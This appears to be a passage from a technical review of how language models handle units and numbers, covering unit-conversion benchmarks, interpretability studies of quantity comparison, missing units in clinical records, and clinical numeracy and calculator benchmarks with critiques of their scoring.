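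The explanations made answers longer and so more expensive. For the large models, the cost rose by 302% for currencies, to about four times the original, and by 185% to 210% for weights and distances. One passage in the paper describes the currency cost as rising "to 300%", which would be only three times the original, but the results table gives increases. Bui and colleagues argue that this disadvantages people who use less common units, because they must pay more for an equally good answer.

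The currency questions are the closest parallel to laboratory conversions, because every currency has its own exchange rate, just as every substance has its own factor between mg/dL and mmol/L. The large models recovered on currencies when they wrote out the steps, which suggests that they can recall and apply many separate factors that way. Bui and colleagues included no medical facts, however. Both µmol/L and mg/dL are common units for creatinine in medical writing, so the loss from switching between them may be closer to the loss for miles than for ken.

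### Word problems restated in a smaller unit

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* has the cleanest design of these tests. It compares 1,000 pairs of short word problems. One version in each pair gives the quantities in the unit of the answer, and the other gives them in a smaller unit. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres but did not convert the result, and answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

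Changing the unit lowered Mistral's accuracy from 98.0% to 69.9%, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 99.7% to 97.1%. It did not measurably affect any of the three versions of Qwen3.5. In the same test, rewriting decimals as fractions without changing the unit lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The Qwen models were therefore sensitive to how a number is written, which a test of units alone would not have shown.

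Most of Mistral's errors came from two of the four problem types. It got 44% right when multiplying a length and 61% when taking a fraction of a capacity, but 98% when adding two volumes. Pooled figures such as 69.9% therefore depend heavily on which problems the test includes.

Answer length may explain the difference between the models. The researcher had turned off the reasoning modes of Mistral and Qwen, but Qwen still typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens on the unit problems, while Mistral wrote about 11. Mistral might do much better with its reasoning mode on, but the study did not test this or include any of the leading commercial models. Even with more reasoning, a model may not notice a wrong unit. In *Fragile Thoughts*, models often checked their work after a planted arithmetic error, but all except the larger ones frequently let planted unit errors pass without comment.

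### Units in physics and chemistry benchmarks

Tests built from physics and chemistry problems don't always check the unit of an answer. *SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) collected 869 problems from university textbooks, on which the best model at the time scored 43%. *SciBench* stored the unit of each answer separately from the number and moved powers of ten into the unit, so an answer of 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m became the number 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". A program that checks only the 2.2 can't detect a wrong power of ten, the most common result of a metric conversion error.

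Some of the problems are also unclear about units. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (2026) includes an expert review of the same collection and describes a problem whose answer is either 27 or 113 kJ/mol, depending on the unit of one constant. The two answers differ by a factor of 4.2, the number of joules in a calorie. A model that assumes a different unit from the answer key would be marked wrong for a reasonable reading.

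Newer tests can mark units more carefully. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* converts the model's answer and the reference answer to a common unit before comparing them, and accepts a difference of up to 5%. This method accepts a correct answer in an unexpected unit but still rejects one that is wrong by a factor of ten. The 5% margin would also allow the 3% error from the rounded creatinine factor.

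The marking program can also cause apparent failures. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, the first program didn't recognize numbers such as 1.494 × 10⁴, and Mistral scored 0.5% on problems in scientific notation. With a corrected program, the same answers scored 99.6%.

*Enhancing Quantitative Reasoning Skills of Large Language Models through Dimension Perception* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models notice when a conversion is impossible. The researchers set a "unit trap" that treated poundals, which measure force, as convertible to dynes per centimetre, which measure force per length. ChatGPT made the conversion. The researchers then built a database of 1,778 units with their dimensions and used it to train a small model, which solved 50.7% of word problems with units, compared with 43.6% for GPT-4.

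A dimensional check would catch only some mistakes in medical calculations. It would flag a creatinine of 134 µmol/L entered as 134 mg/dL, because the two units have different dimensions. It would miss 134 µmol/L entered as 134 mmol/L, which has the right dimension but is a thousand times too large. It would also reject a correct conversion from µmol/L to mg/dL unless it had the molar mass of creatinine.

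Error counts suggest that units cause few of the mistakes models make in science. *CMPhysBench* (2025) sorted the errors 17 models made on condensed matter physics problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made 4 errors with units or dimensions, compared with 147 from misused concepts and 116 in mathematics or logic. No model made more than 6 unit errors, and these were under 2% of each model's total. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which covers many subjects and includes several medical datasets, reports a similar figure of 1.82% for unit conversion errors.

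These low figures could mean that models handle units well, or that the questions seldom require a conversion. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports the second explanation for at least one set of 3,000 physics questions. Among the answers with a labelled prefix category, 78% used a unit with no prefix, and the most common prefixes were kilo and centi. A model could do well on such questions and still confuse micrograms with milligrams.

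## How models compare quantities in different units internally

When a model gets a question wrong after a change of unit, the answer alone rarely shows why. With open models, researchers can also examine the internal state, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token while producing its answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* for questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

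### Two accounts of a comparison

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, most people would convert 1.2 m to 120 cm. On the conversion account, a model similarly puts both quantities on a common scale and compares their sizes. On the heuristic account, the model compares the numbers (110 is more than 1.2) and the units (a metre is longer than a centimetre) separately, then takes a weighted sum of these cues. Sasaki and colleagues call a comparison rule a heuristic if it gives the wrong answer for at least some pairs. "Choose the larger number" and "choose the larger unit" are both heuristics.

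They measure how close a comparison is with the quantity margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s(u₁) and s(u₂) are the sizes of their units relative to a base unit such as the metre. The logarithms are to base 10, so a margin of 1 means the first quantity is ten times the second, and a negative margin means the second is larger.

| Comparison | Number difference (log r₁ − log r₂) | Unit difference (log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)) | Margin | Larger quantity |
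|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 cm and 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 1.2 m |
| 130 cm and 1.2 m | 2.03 | −2 | 0.03 | 130 cm |
| 900 mg and 1.2 g | 2.88 | −3 | −0.12 | 1.2 g |
| 900 g and 1.2 mg | 2.88 | 3 | 5.88 | 900 g |

The margin is the sum of the number difference and the unit difference. When two metric units differ, this sum is close to zero only if the two differences have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. The number and unit cues therefore conflict in every close comparison between different metric units, and their directions don't determine the answer. For example, 110 cm and 130 cm both have a larger number and a smaller unit than 1.2 m, but 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer. A model that used only the directions would answer both comparisons the same way and get one wrong.

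### Accuracy when the quantities are close

Sasaki and colleagues tested five Qwen3 models and two Olmo 3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to name the larger of two quantities without writing out any steps first. The questions covered length and mass, in metric units, imperial units or a mixture. The researchers sorted 5,000 comparisons by the margin between the two quantities into 18 bins of about 278 each, and measured accuracy in each bin.

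All seven models did well when the quantities were far apart and worse as the margin approached zero. The table shows one set of results, apparently for Qwen3-4B-Base, from a check on whether the answer format mattered.

| Larger quantity ÷ smaller quantity | Wrote the quantity, second larger | Wrote the quantity, first larger | Chose A or B, second larger | Chose A or B, first larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
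| 1 to 1.6 | 79% | 75% | 82% | 79% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 88% | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 93% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Comparisons between metric and imperial units were usually harder than those within one system. Writing "centimeter" instead of "cm" usually helped a little. Swapping the order of the two quantities made little difference, with Qwen3-4B-Base choosing the same quantity in 93.9% of cases.

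This pattern fits both accounts. A model that converted both quantities with a small random error would also confuse close quantities and compare distant ones correctly.

### Predicting the model's preference

To tell the accounts apart, Sasaki and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to the two quantities to measure how strongly it preferred one answer. They then fitted regressions, formulas that predict one number from others. Each regression had different inputs, such as the true margin or the two signed cues. One cue records only which side has the larger number, and the other records only which side has the larger unit. They fitted the regressions on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 new ones.

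Across all metric lengths, the margin explained 69% of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, and the signed cues explained 82%. This difference was much larger near the boundary, where the margin is between −0.2 and 0.2 and the larger quantity is at most 1.6 times the smaller.

| Units, near-boundary cases only | True margin | Both quantities on a common scale | Two signed cues |
|---|---|---|---|
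| Metric length | 2.2% | 3.5% | 76.3% |
| Imperial length | 2.1% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| Metric mass | 1.6% | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Metric and imperial mass | 1.0% | 1.5% | 63.5% |
| Metric and imperial length | −5.7% | −5.7% | −6.0% |

A negative figure means the formula did worse than predicting the average preference every time. In the last row, neither the signed cues nor the margin was useful. Some of these units are almost the same size (a yard is 0.91 m), which may be why knowing the larger unit helped so little. Sasaki and colleagues write that signed cues explain the model's behaviour well across unit settings, but this did not hold for mixed lengths in their own results. More detailed cues, which also record roughly how large each difference is, explained 30% for mixed lengths.

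The 2% for the true margin also makes the conversion account look weaker than it is. A model that converted perfectly would switch abruptly from one answer to the other at a margin of zero, which a straight line can't fit. A further test on metric lengths replaced the straight lines with small neural networks, which can fit curves. Near the boundary, networks given the two quantities on a common scale explained 36% of the variance, and networks given the number and unit differences explained 74%. The heuristic account still explains about twice as much of the variance, compared with more than twenty times as much when straight lines were used.

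The directions of the cues can't be the whole explanation either. A model that relied on them alone would get only about half of the near-boundary pairs with different units right, but accuracy in the first row of the earlier table is 75% to 82%. Those figures may include pairs with the same unit, though, for which the larger number is always the right answer.

### Changing the internal state

A cue can predict an answer without causing it, so Sasaki and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to replace parts of the model's internal state while it was working.

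1. The model reads a base comparison, 2 m and 7 m. Left alone, it would answer 7 m.
2. It also reads two source comparisons. In 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96. In 5 km and 20 m, the unit difference is 3.
3. The researchers copy the part of the state that should hold the number difference from one source, and the part that should hold the unit difference from the other, into the base comparison.
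4. The copied values add up to 4.96, which is positive. If the parts hold what they should, the model now chooses its first quantity, 2 m.

The method uses 20,000 of these replacements to learn which parts of the state to copy. The researchers then count how many of 1,000 new replacements produce the predicted answer. Guessing would be right half the time.

For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, replacing the number and unit differences gave the predicted answer 89.1% of the time, averaged over three layers. Replacing the two quantities on a common scale did so 80.8% of the time, and replacing the two numbers and two units separately did so 77.7% of the time. When the researchers copied the right parts into each other's places, or used random parts, the rate fell to about 50%. The three methods ranked in the same order across most layers of the other models.

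The eight-point advantage does not rule out conversion. Replacements based on a common scale still worked far better than chance, so the state must also hold some information about the converted sizes. The interventions suggest that the model handles numbers and units separately, but they do not show that its method is only approximate. A model that added the exact number difference to the exact unit difference would get the true margin and always be right. The evidence that the model combines them crudely comes from the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in the same model.

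Models may compare numbers without units differently. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model represents the size of each number along a separate direction in its internal state and adds the two representations. Twelve neurons (the small computing elements of the network) then contribute to the comparison, some only for particular ranges of numbers. This resembles the conversion account more than the heuristic one, because the model combines the sizes of both numbers before comparing them. However, Sasaki and colleagues tested different models, so units may not explain the difference. Hindupur and colleagues also warn that distributed alignment search, which they used too, can find shortcuts that the model does not normally rely on.

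### Arithmetic by heuristics

The heuristic account of units builds on earlier work on arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they completed arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. One neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because many neurons each slightly raise the probability of that answer, a mechanism the researchers call a "bag of heuristics".

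Researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognizable pattern. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons together supported the correct answer slightly less strongly than in sums it got right, even though there were enough of them.

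If medical calculations work this way, a model could have learned that converting creatinine from µmol/L to mg/dL means dividing by 88.4 and still make an arithmetic error, because no part of it carries out division as a fixed procedure. A model that wrongly judges 900 mg to be more than 1.2 g may be making a different kind of mistake, since it may not have converted the units at all.

Researchers disagree about how far heuristics explain models' arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate groups of neurons for each digit position of the result, and concludes that models also use a structured method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists further evidence on both sides, including a proposal that models add by arranging numbers on a helix. The method could also depend on tokenization. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that put several digits in one token, and caution that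 models with single-digit tokens might work differently. But Sasaki and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Olmo 3 compare quantities in similar ways, even though only Olmo 3 groups digits in threes.

Clinical questions are also longer than arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers identified a set of model components that handled simple text prompts but failed on word problems and code. The mechanism a model uses for short calculations may therefore be only part of what it uses for a patient's case.

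### Numbers that models represent but fail to report

A model may also have the right information and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, got 94%. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

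Yuchi and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict which number is larger. Its accuracy ranged from 93.5% to 98.9% across the same seven models. The internal state therefore contained the information needed for the correct answer, even when the model's own answer was no better than a guess.

However, the probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 8,000 examples of the task, while the models were given one example in the prompt. Llama 2 chose whichever position had held the correct answer in that example. Training the models on the same 8,000 examples raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and adding the probe's errors to the training signal raised it to 95%. Much of the original gap may therefore reflect the models' unfamiliarity with the task. A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information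 the probe detects.

Yuchi and colleagues did not test units, although they mention that 5 miles is more than 50 metres. If the same gap between internal representation and answer exists for units, a model could represent 1.2 g as more than 900 mg and still answer that 900 mg is larger. Better knowledge of conversion factors would not correct that mistake.

### Answers that include a written conversion

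Sasaki and colleagues tested models that answer immediately. There are reasons to doubt that their finding carries over to models that write out a conversion, though this is uncertain. Rough cues, such as which number and which unit is larger, are often enough for a comparison, which has only two possible answers. They aren't enough to convert 134 µmol/L into 1.516 mg/dL, because a conversion has to produce a particular number.

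Sasaki and colleagues also looked at some answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of the same size that reasons in writing before it answers. Asked about 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it wrote that 1 cm is 10 mm, converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose the second. It also did the conversion for 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, but added that 0.047 mm is "a tiny fraction of a millimeter". The researchers selected these examples and gave no accuracy figures. They did not examine the model's internal state, which they say would be difficult because a reasoning model may spread the relevant information over many tokens.

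Research on other comparisons suggests that immediate and reasoned answers can depend on different processes. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested language models on familiar rankings, such as countries by population, and on invented ones that the prompt described one pair at a time. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in familiar rankings, much as it rises with the quantity margin. In invented rankings, accuracy fell with distance, because comparing items further apart takes more steps of deduction. Russin and colleagues also trained small networks on one ranking and then gave them a prompt that reversed it. The networks' immediate answers followed the learned ranking, and they switched to the ranking in the prompt only when they could reason in steps.

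By analogy, a model might rely on rough cues when it compares quantities immediately, but convert the units properly when it writes out its working. This would fit the results of *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, where the Qwen3.5 models wrote long answers and lost no accuracy when the unit changed. But even a written conversion includes steps that the model must do without writing out any working, such as recalling the factor and choosing whether to multiply or divide. None of these experiments shows how the model does these steps.

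Unlike lengths and masses, laboratory results can require a conversion factor that depends on the substance. Suppose the question is whether 134 µmol/L is higher or lower than 1.6 mg/dL. For creatinine (conversion factor 88.4), 1.6 mg/dL is higher, with a margin of −0.02. For bilirubin (conversion factor 17.1), 134 µmol/L is higher, with a margin of 0.69. The numbers and units are the same in both questions, so a model must also take the substance into account to answer both correctly. Sasaki and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

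## Reading measurements from notes when units are missing or abbreviated

The tests described so far always included the unit, but patients' records often leave it out. Without it, a reader may not know which number belongs to which measurement in a line such as "HR 88, BP 120/70, RR 18". Or the reader may know that a number is a glucose result but not whether 18 means 18 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, or 18 mmol/L, which is high. The main experiment on language models and missing units tested only whether models match numbers to the right measurement.

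### How often real records lack units

How often the unit is missing depends heavily on the measurement. *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes* (Denaxas, Shah and colleagues, 2020) found that in British general-practice records, the unit was missing for 78% of blood pressures, 49% of results for FEV1 (the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second), and 5% of results for four types of white blood cell count. The missing units probably do little harm for blood pressure, since British doctors nearly always measure it in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

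Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.34 billion laboratory results from American cancer patients. The data belong to ConcertAI, which employs both researchers and paid for the study. Of the results, 92.7% had a unit, but only 73.1% had the unit the researchers had chosen as standard for the test. Many of the others were still usable because they had the standard unit under another name or a unit that could be converted to it by a known factor.

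One common error was a missing prefix, which turned mg/dL into g/dL. When a result is in g/dL, the researchers' program decides whether the prefix is missing by checking which of the two units gives a plausible value. The published extract of their conversion table also seems to contain a unit error, since it gives a factor of 1 for converting g/L to mg/dL, but 1 g/L is 100 mg/dL.

*Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which combines data on kidney patients from several sources, lists eight different units for creatinine. They include "mmol", which lacks a volume, and "microU/L", which is normally used for enzyme activity.

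Researchers can often recover a missing unit if they have enough data. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, pooled records from 55 American contributors. When all of a contributor's results for a test lacked units, they compared the spread of its values with the spread across all contributors. They inferred a unit for 78.2% of the records without one. A language model reading one patient's notes has too few values for this comparison, but it can still rule out implausible units. For example, a creatinine of 134 makes sense in µmol/L but not in mg/dL.

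All four studies counted units in databases, so the rates in free-text notes may be different.

### The same vital signs in three formats

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, built a benchmark called ClinicNumRobBench from the vital signs of 200 emergency patients, with 1 to 50 records each. The values come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. A program presented the same values to the models in three formats:

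- **Structured:** a list of labelled fields, as a hospital computer system might export it.
- **Fixed template:** one standard sentence per record, with full names and units.
- **Note style:** wording taken from about 2,300 real patient notes, with the original numbers replaced by those from MIMIC-IV.

The researchers tested 17 models on four operations. The table compares GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model from the same company.

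| Operation and example | Questions | GPT-5, structured | GPT-5, note style | GPT-4.1 mini, structured | GPT-4.1 mini, note style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: the heart rate at a given time | 240 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic: the mean arterial pressure at a given time | 600 | 97.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 92.5% |
| Comparison: when a vital sign first exceeded a threshold | 383 | 86.7% | 72.2% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
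| Aggregation: how many records show a fast heart rate | 201 | 78.6% | 62.2% | 82.6% | 71.6% |

These counts add up to 1,424 questions, but the paper gives a total of 1,624, as does the version Nguyen and colleagues published at a conference in July 2026. The smaller total is probably right, because applying GPT-4.1 mini's percentages to the counts in the table always gives a whole number of questions.

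GPT-5 found single values almost perfectly in both formats, but it scored 14 points lower on comparison and 16 points lower on aggregation in note style. Both operations depend on many values. A model that reads each value correctly 98.8% of the time will read 20 values all correctly only about 78% of the time, so even rare reading errors can lead to many wrong counts. Reading errors can't explain all of GPT-5's mistakes, though, since it miscounted in a fifth of the structured cases, where its retrieval was perfect.

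### What exact-match scoring contributes

GPT-4.1 mini beat GPT-5 on comparison and aggregation in all three formats, which is surprising enough to raise questions about the scoring. An answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from small differences such as a trailing ".0". For comparison questions, the reference is a date and time in a set format, but the published prompt specifies only that the answer be short and direct. A model that picked the right record but included seconds in the time could therefore be marked wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

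Some comparison questions may also have more than one right answer. If two records tie for the highest heart rate and the reference lists only one of them, a model can give a correct answer and be marked wrong. On structured records, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B in reasoning mode both got 86 of 96 questions right when asked for the time of the highest value, and 89 of 96 for the lowest. Both got at least 97% right on questions about crossing a threshold. Ties would explain why two unrelated models have identical scores, but the paper doesn't mention them.

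Exact matching also penalizes rounding errors in arithmetic. As the number of operations rose from one to three, accuracy in note style fell from 96.5% to 88.5% for GPT-4.1 mini. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 95.5% to 68.0% without reasoning, but only from 96.0% to 93.0% with reasoning. But the scoring rules were the same for every format, so they probably explain little of the drop in accuracy from structured records to note style.

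The benchmark may contain a unit error. According to MIMIC's *The vitalsign table*, the database stores temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit, with some Celsius values entered by mistake. The benchmark's template labels them °C, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no conversion. If they didn't convert the values, a normal temperature of 98.1°F would appear as 98.1°C. One question type asks the model to convert the temperature to Fahrenheit, and the reference answer would then be 208.6°F. A model that corrected the mistake and answered 98.1°F would be marked wrong.

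### Removing the units and nothing else

Changing the note style changes the wording, length, names and units together. To separate these effects, Nguyen and colleagues went back to the fixed template and changed one or two features at a time. From "heart rate 88 bpm" (beats per minute), they removed the unit ("heart rate 88"), abbreviated the name ("HR 88 bpm"), or did both ("HR 88"). Another version changed the separators, such as commas and colons. Fourteen models, not including GPT-5, answered the aggregation questions in each version. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of them.

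| Model | Full template | Units removed | Names abbreviated | Both | Separators changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 59.7% | −2.0 | −6.2 | −14.9 | −6.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.8% | −4.0 | −10.5 | −13.0 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | −4.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 30.9% | +2.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | −0.3 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 82.6% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
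| Average of all 14 | 46.4% | −1.4 | −3.5 | −4.8 | −1.8 |

The questions are about how many records show, for example, a fast heart rate, a mean arterial pressure above 100 mmHg, or a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) above 0.7. None of these requires converting a unit, so the models can't have lost points through faulty conversion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a unit helps a model match a number to the right vital sign, since "mmHg" marks a blood pressure and "bpm" a heart rate, and that the model is more likely to take the wrong number when units are missing.

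The explanation is plausible, but the results support it only weakly. Removing the units lowered scores by 1.4 points on average, or about three questions in 201. Changing the separators lowered them slightly more, and Nguyen and colleagues call that effect negligible. If units serve as a backup clue to what a number measures, removing them should lower scores more when the names are abbreviated, but the average drop was 1.4 points with either full or abbreviated names. Phi-3.5-mini fits the explanation because it lost far more from removing units and abbreviating names together than from the two changes separately. But Llama 3.1 8B lost less from both changes than from either one, and UltraMedical improved.

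The stronger models barely needed the units, but that may not hold for laboratory results. Each vital sign in this test has one usual unit, so "heart rate 88" is clear without it, whereas a glucose of 18 is ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any measurement whose number could mean different things without a unit.

Abbreviations and missing units also account for only a small part of the loss in note style. On aggregation, GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.5 points lower in note style than with the fixed template, but abbreviating the names and removing the units lowered its score by only 2.9 points. For Qwen3 8B with reasoning, the losses were 19.4 and 2.0 points. The note-style texts averaged 1,480 tokens, compared with 551 for the fixed template, and their wording varied from record to record, so the models had more to search through.

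Wrong values in the note-style texts may also have contributed. To create these texts, GPT-4.1 mini located the vital signs in the original notes and a program replaced them. The researchers checked 100 of these texts by hand and found that 96% were correct. If each text was a single record, more than half of the patients with 20 records would have at least one faulty record, though not every fault would change the answer.

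### Numeracy after medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on specialized text. Nguyen and colleagues compared each of six fine-tuned medical models with the general model it was built from. The table gives each medical model's accuracy on structured records, with the general model's score in parentheses.

| Medical model (general model) | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
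|---|---|---|---|
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5-mini) | 22.0% (75.8%) | 29.5% (53.3%) | 15.9% (55.2%) |
| MedGemma 4B (Gemma 3 4B) | 71.3% (79.2%) | 1.6% (63.5%) | 15.9% (41.8%) |
| Meditron3 7B (Qwen2.5 7B) | 83.3% (89.2%) | 36.3% (67.4%) | 50.3% (60.2%) |
| Meditron3 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.3% (60.8%) | 2.4% (18.4%) | 15.4% (15.9%) |
| UltraMedical 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 66.7% (60.8%) | 27.2% (18.4%) | 31.3% (15.9%) |
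| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59.8% (60.8%) | 49.6% (18.4%) | 35.3% (15.9%) |

Four of the six medical models did worse than their general model on every operation. MediPhi lost the most in arithmetic, at 54 points. That comparison may be unfair, because the results table labels its general model, Phi-3.5-mini, as running in reasoning mode and has no such label for MediPhi.

MedGemma's score of 1.6% on comparison is also suspicious, since it retrieved single values correctly 97.5% of the time. Patients had perhaps ten records on average, judging by the length of the texts, so picking a time at random would have scored higher. MedGemma may often have answered in a form that the scoring program rejected.

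The exceptions are UltraMedical and HuatuoGPT-o1, which were trained on worked reasoning and beat Llama 3.1 on comparison and aggregation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such training can preserve or even improve numeracy. In note style, however, UltraMedical fell below Llama 3.1 on all four operations, dropping to 42.7% in arithmetic against Llama's 66.3%, while HuatuoGPT-o1 kept a small lead only on comparison and aggregation.

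Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025), who developed MediPhi, report in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* that training on medical text made their models worse at abilities such as following instructions and handling long inputs, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they blended the parameters of each medical model with those of the original Phi-3.5-mini. They then trained the combined model on 2.5 million artificial examples of clinical language tasks, and Nguyen and colleagues tested the resulting version. MediPhi could have lost arithmetic ability during this final training, since it came after the blending. Corbeil and colleagues might not have noticed, because the 12 datasets in their evaluation cover tasks such as summarizing notes and assigning diagnosis codes, not calculation.

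A separate experiment supports the idea that medical training can weaken a model's mathematics. In *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on medical reasoning problems, and its performance in mathematics fell. The decline was smaller when they mixed the medical data with text that the original model had generated from an empty prompt. Training on this text keeps the fine-tuned model's probabilities close to the original's, even on subjects absent from the medical data. This preserved performance in mathematics better than averaging the parameters of the original and fine-tuned models, a method similar to the one used for MediPhi.

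### Numbers in radiology reports

Models have done much better on real radiology reports, where the questions usually concern one document and a few numbers. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three extraction tasks and three judgment tasks, with 300 reports for each.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | o1-mini | GPT-5 mini |
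|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the lowest T-score (bone density) | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Find the largest bile duct diameter, in mm | 86.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Find the largest lung nodule | 95.3% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Judge whether any area has high tracer uptake | 62.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |
| Judge whether the patient has osteoporosis | 79.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |
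| Judge whether the bile duct is dilated | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

The prompts for the judgment tasks included the medical rule. For the bile duct, the upper limit was 6 mm up to the age of 60 and rose by 0.1 mm for each year after that, so a model had to calculate a limit of 7 mm for a 70-year-old. Only the bile duct extraction task required a particular unit, so a model had to convert any diameter reported in centimetres. It was also Llama's weakest extraction task, but Nowroozi and colleagues don't state how many reports needed a conversion, and Llama could also have lost points by giving the diameter of the wrong duct.

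Two human reviewers marked these answers and accepted any wording. In a second experiment, the models had to reply with only the answer, and any extra text counted as an error. Llama's accuracy on T-scores fell from 98.7% to 37.3%, while o1-mini and GPT-5 mini stayed at 99%. Llama's lower score reflects both misread numbers and failures to follow the format, without separating them, and the low scores in ClinicNumRobBench have the same ambiguity.

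When the reviewers sorted the mistakes by type, they found no wrong comparisons or calculations by o1-mini or GPT-5 mini. Llama's most frequent mistake, made in 75 cases, was assuming an uptake value that the report did not contain. All four models made conceptual errors, such as mistaking an image series number for a measurement or another bile duct for the common bile duct.

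## What benchmarks of clinical calculators measure

A clinical calculator is a published formula or scoring rule that turns patient data into a number, such as the Cockcroft–Gault estimate of creatinine clearance. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of the whole calculation, which includes recalling the formula, finding the patient's values in the notes, and computing the result. It has 1,047 questions, each about one patient note, and covers 55 calculators that the medical website MDCalc lists as popular.

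Thirty-six of the calculators are equations. For 33 of these, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer. The other three give dates or durations, which must match exactly. The remaining 19 calculators are scoring rules, which add up points for things such as age and medical history, and their answers must also match exactly.

One question asks for the LDL cholesterol of a 37-year-old man with a total cholesterol of 215 mg/dL, an HDL cholesterol of 10 mg/dL and triglycerides of 385 mg/dL. The formula is

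LDL = total cholesterol − HDL − triglycerides ÷ 5

The right answer is 215 − 10 − 77 = 128 mg/dL, and the benchmark accepts anything from 121.6 to 134.4. GPT-4 chose the right formula and values but made an arithmetic error and answered 142. The formula's division by 5 is right only for mg/dL. If the note had given the results in mmol/L, GPT-4 would have had to convert them first, with one factor for cholesterol and another for triglycerides.

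GPT-4 was the best of the eight models tested in 2024. The table gives its accuracy with three prompts.

| Prompt | Laboratory formulas | Physical measurements | Risk scores | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 14.4% | 34.6% | 14.6% | 20.8% |
| Step by step | 26.3% | 71.3% | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Step by step, with a worked example | 51.7% | 77.5% | 33.8% | 50.9% |

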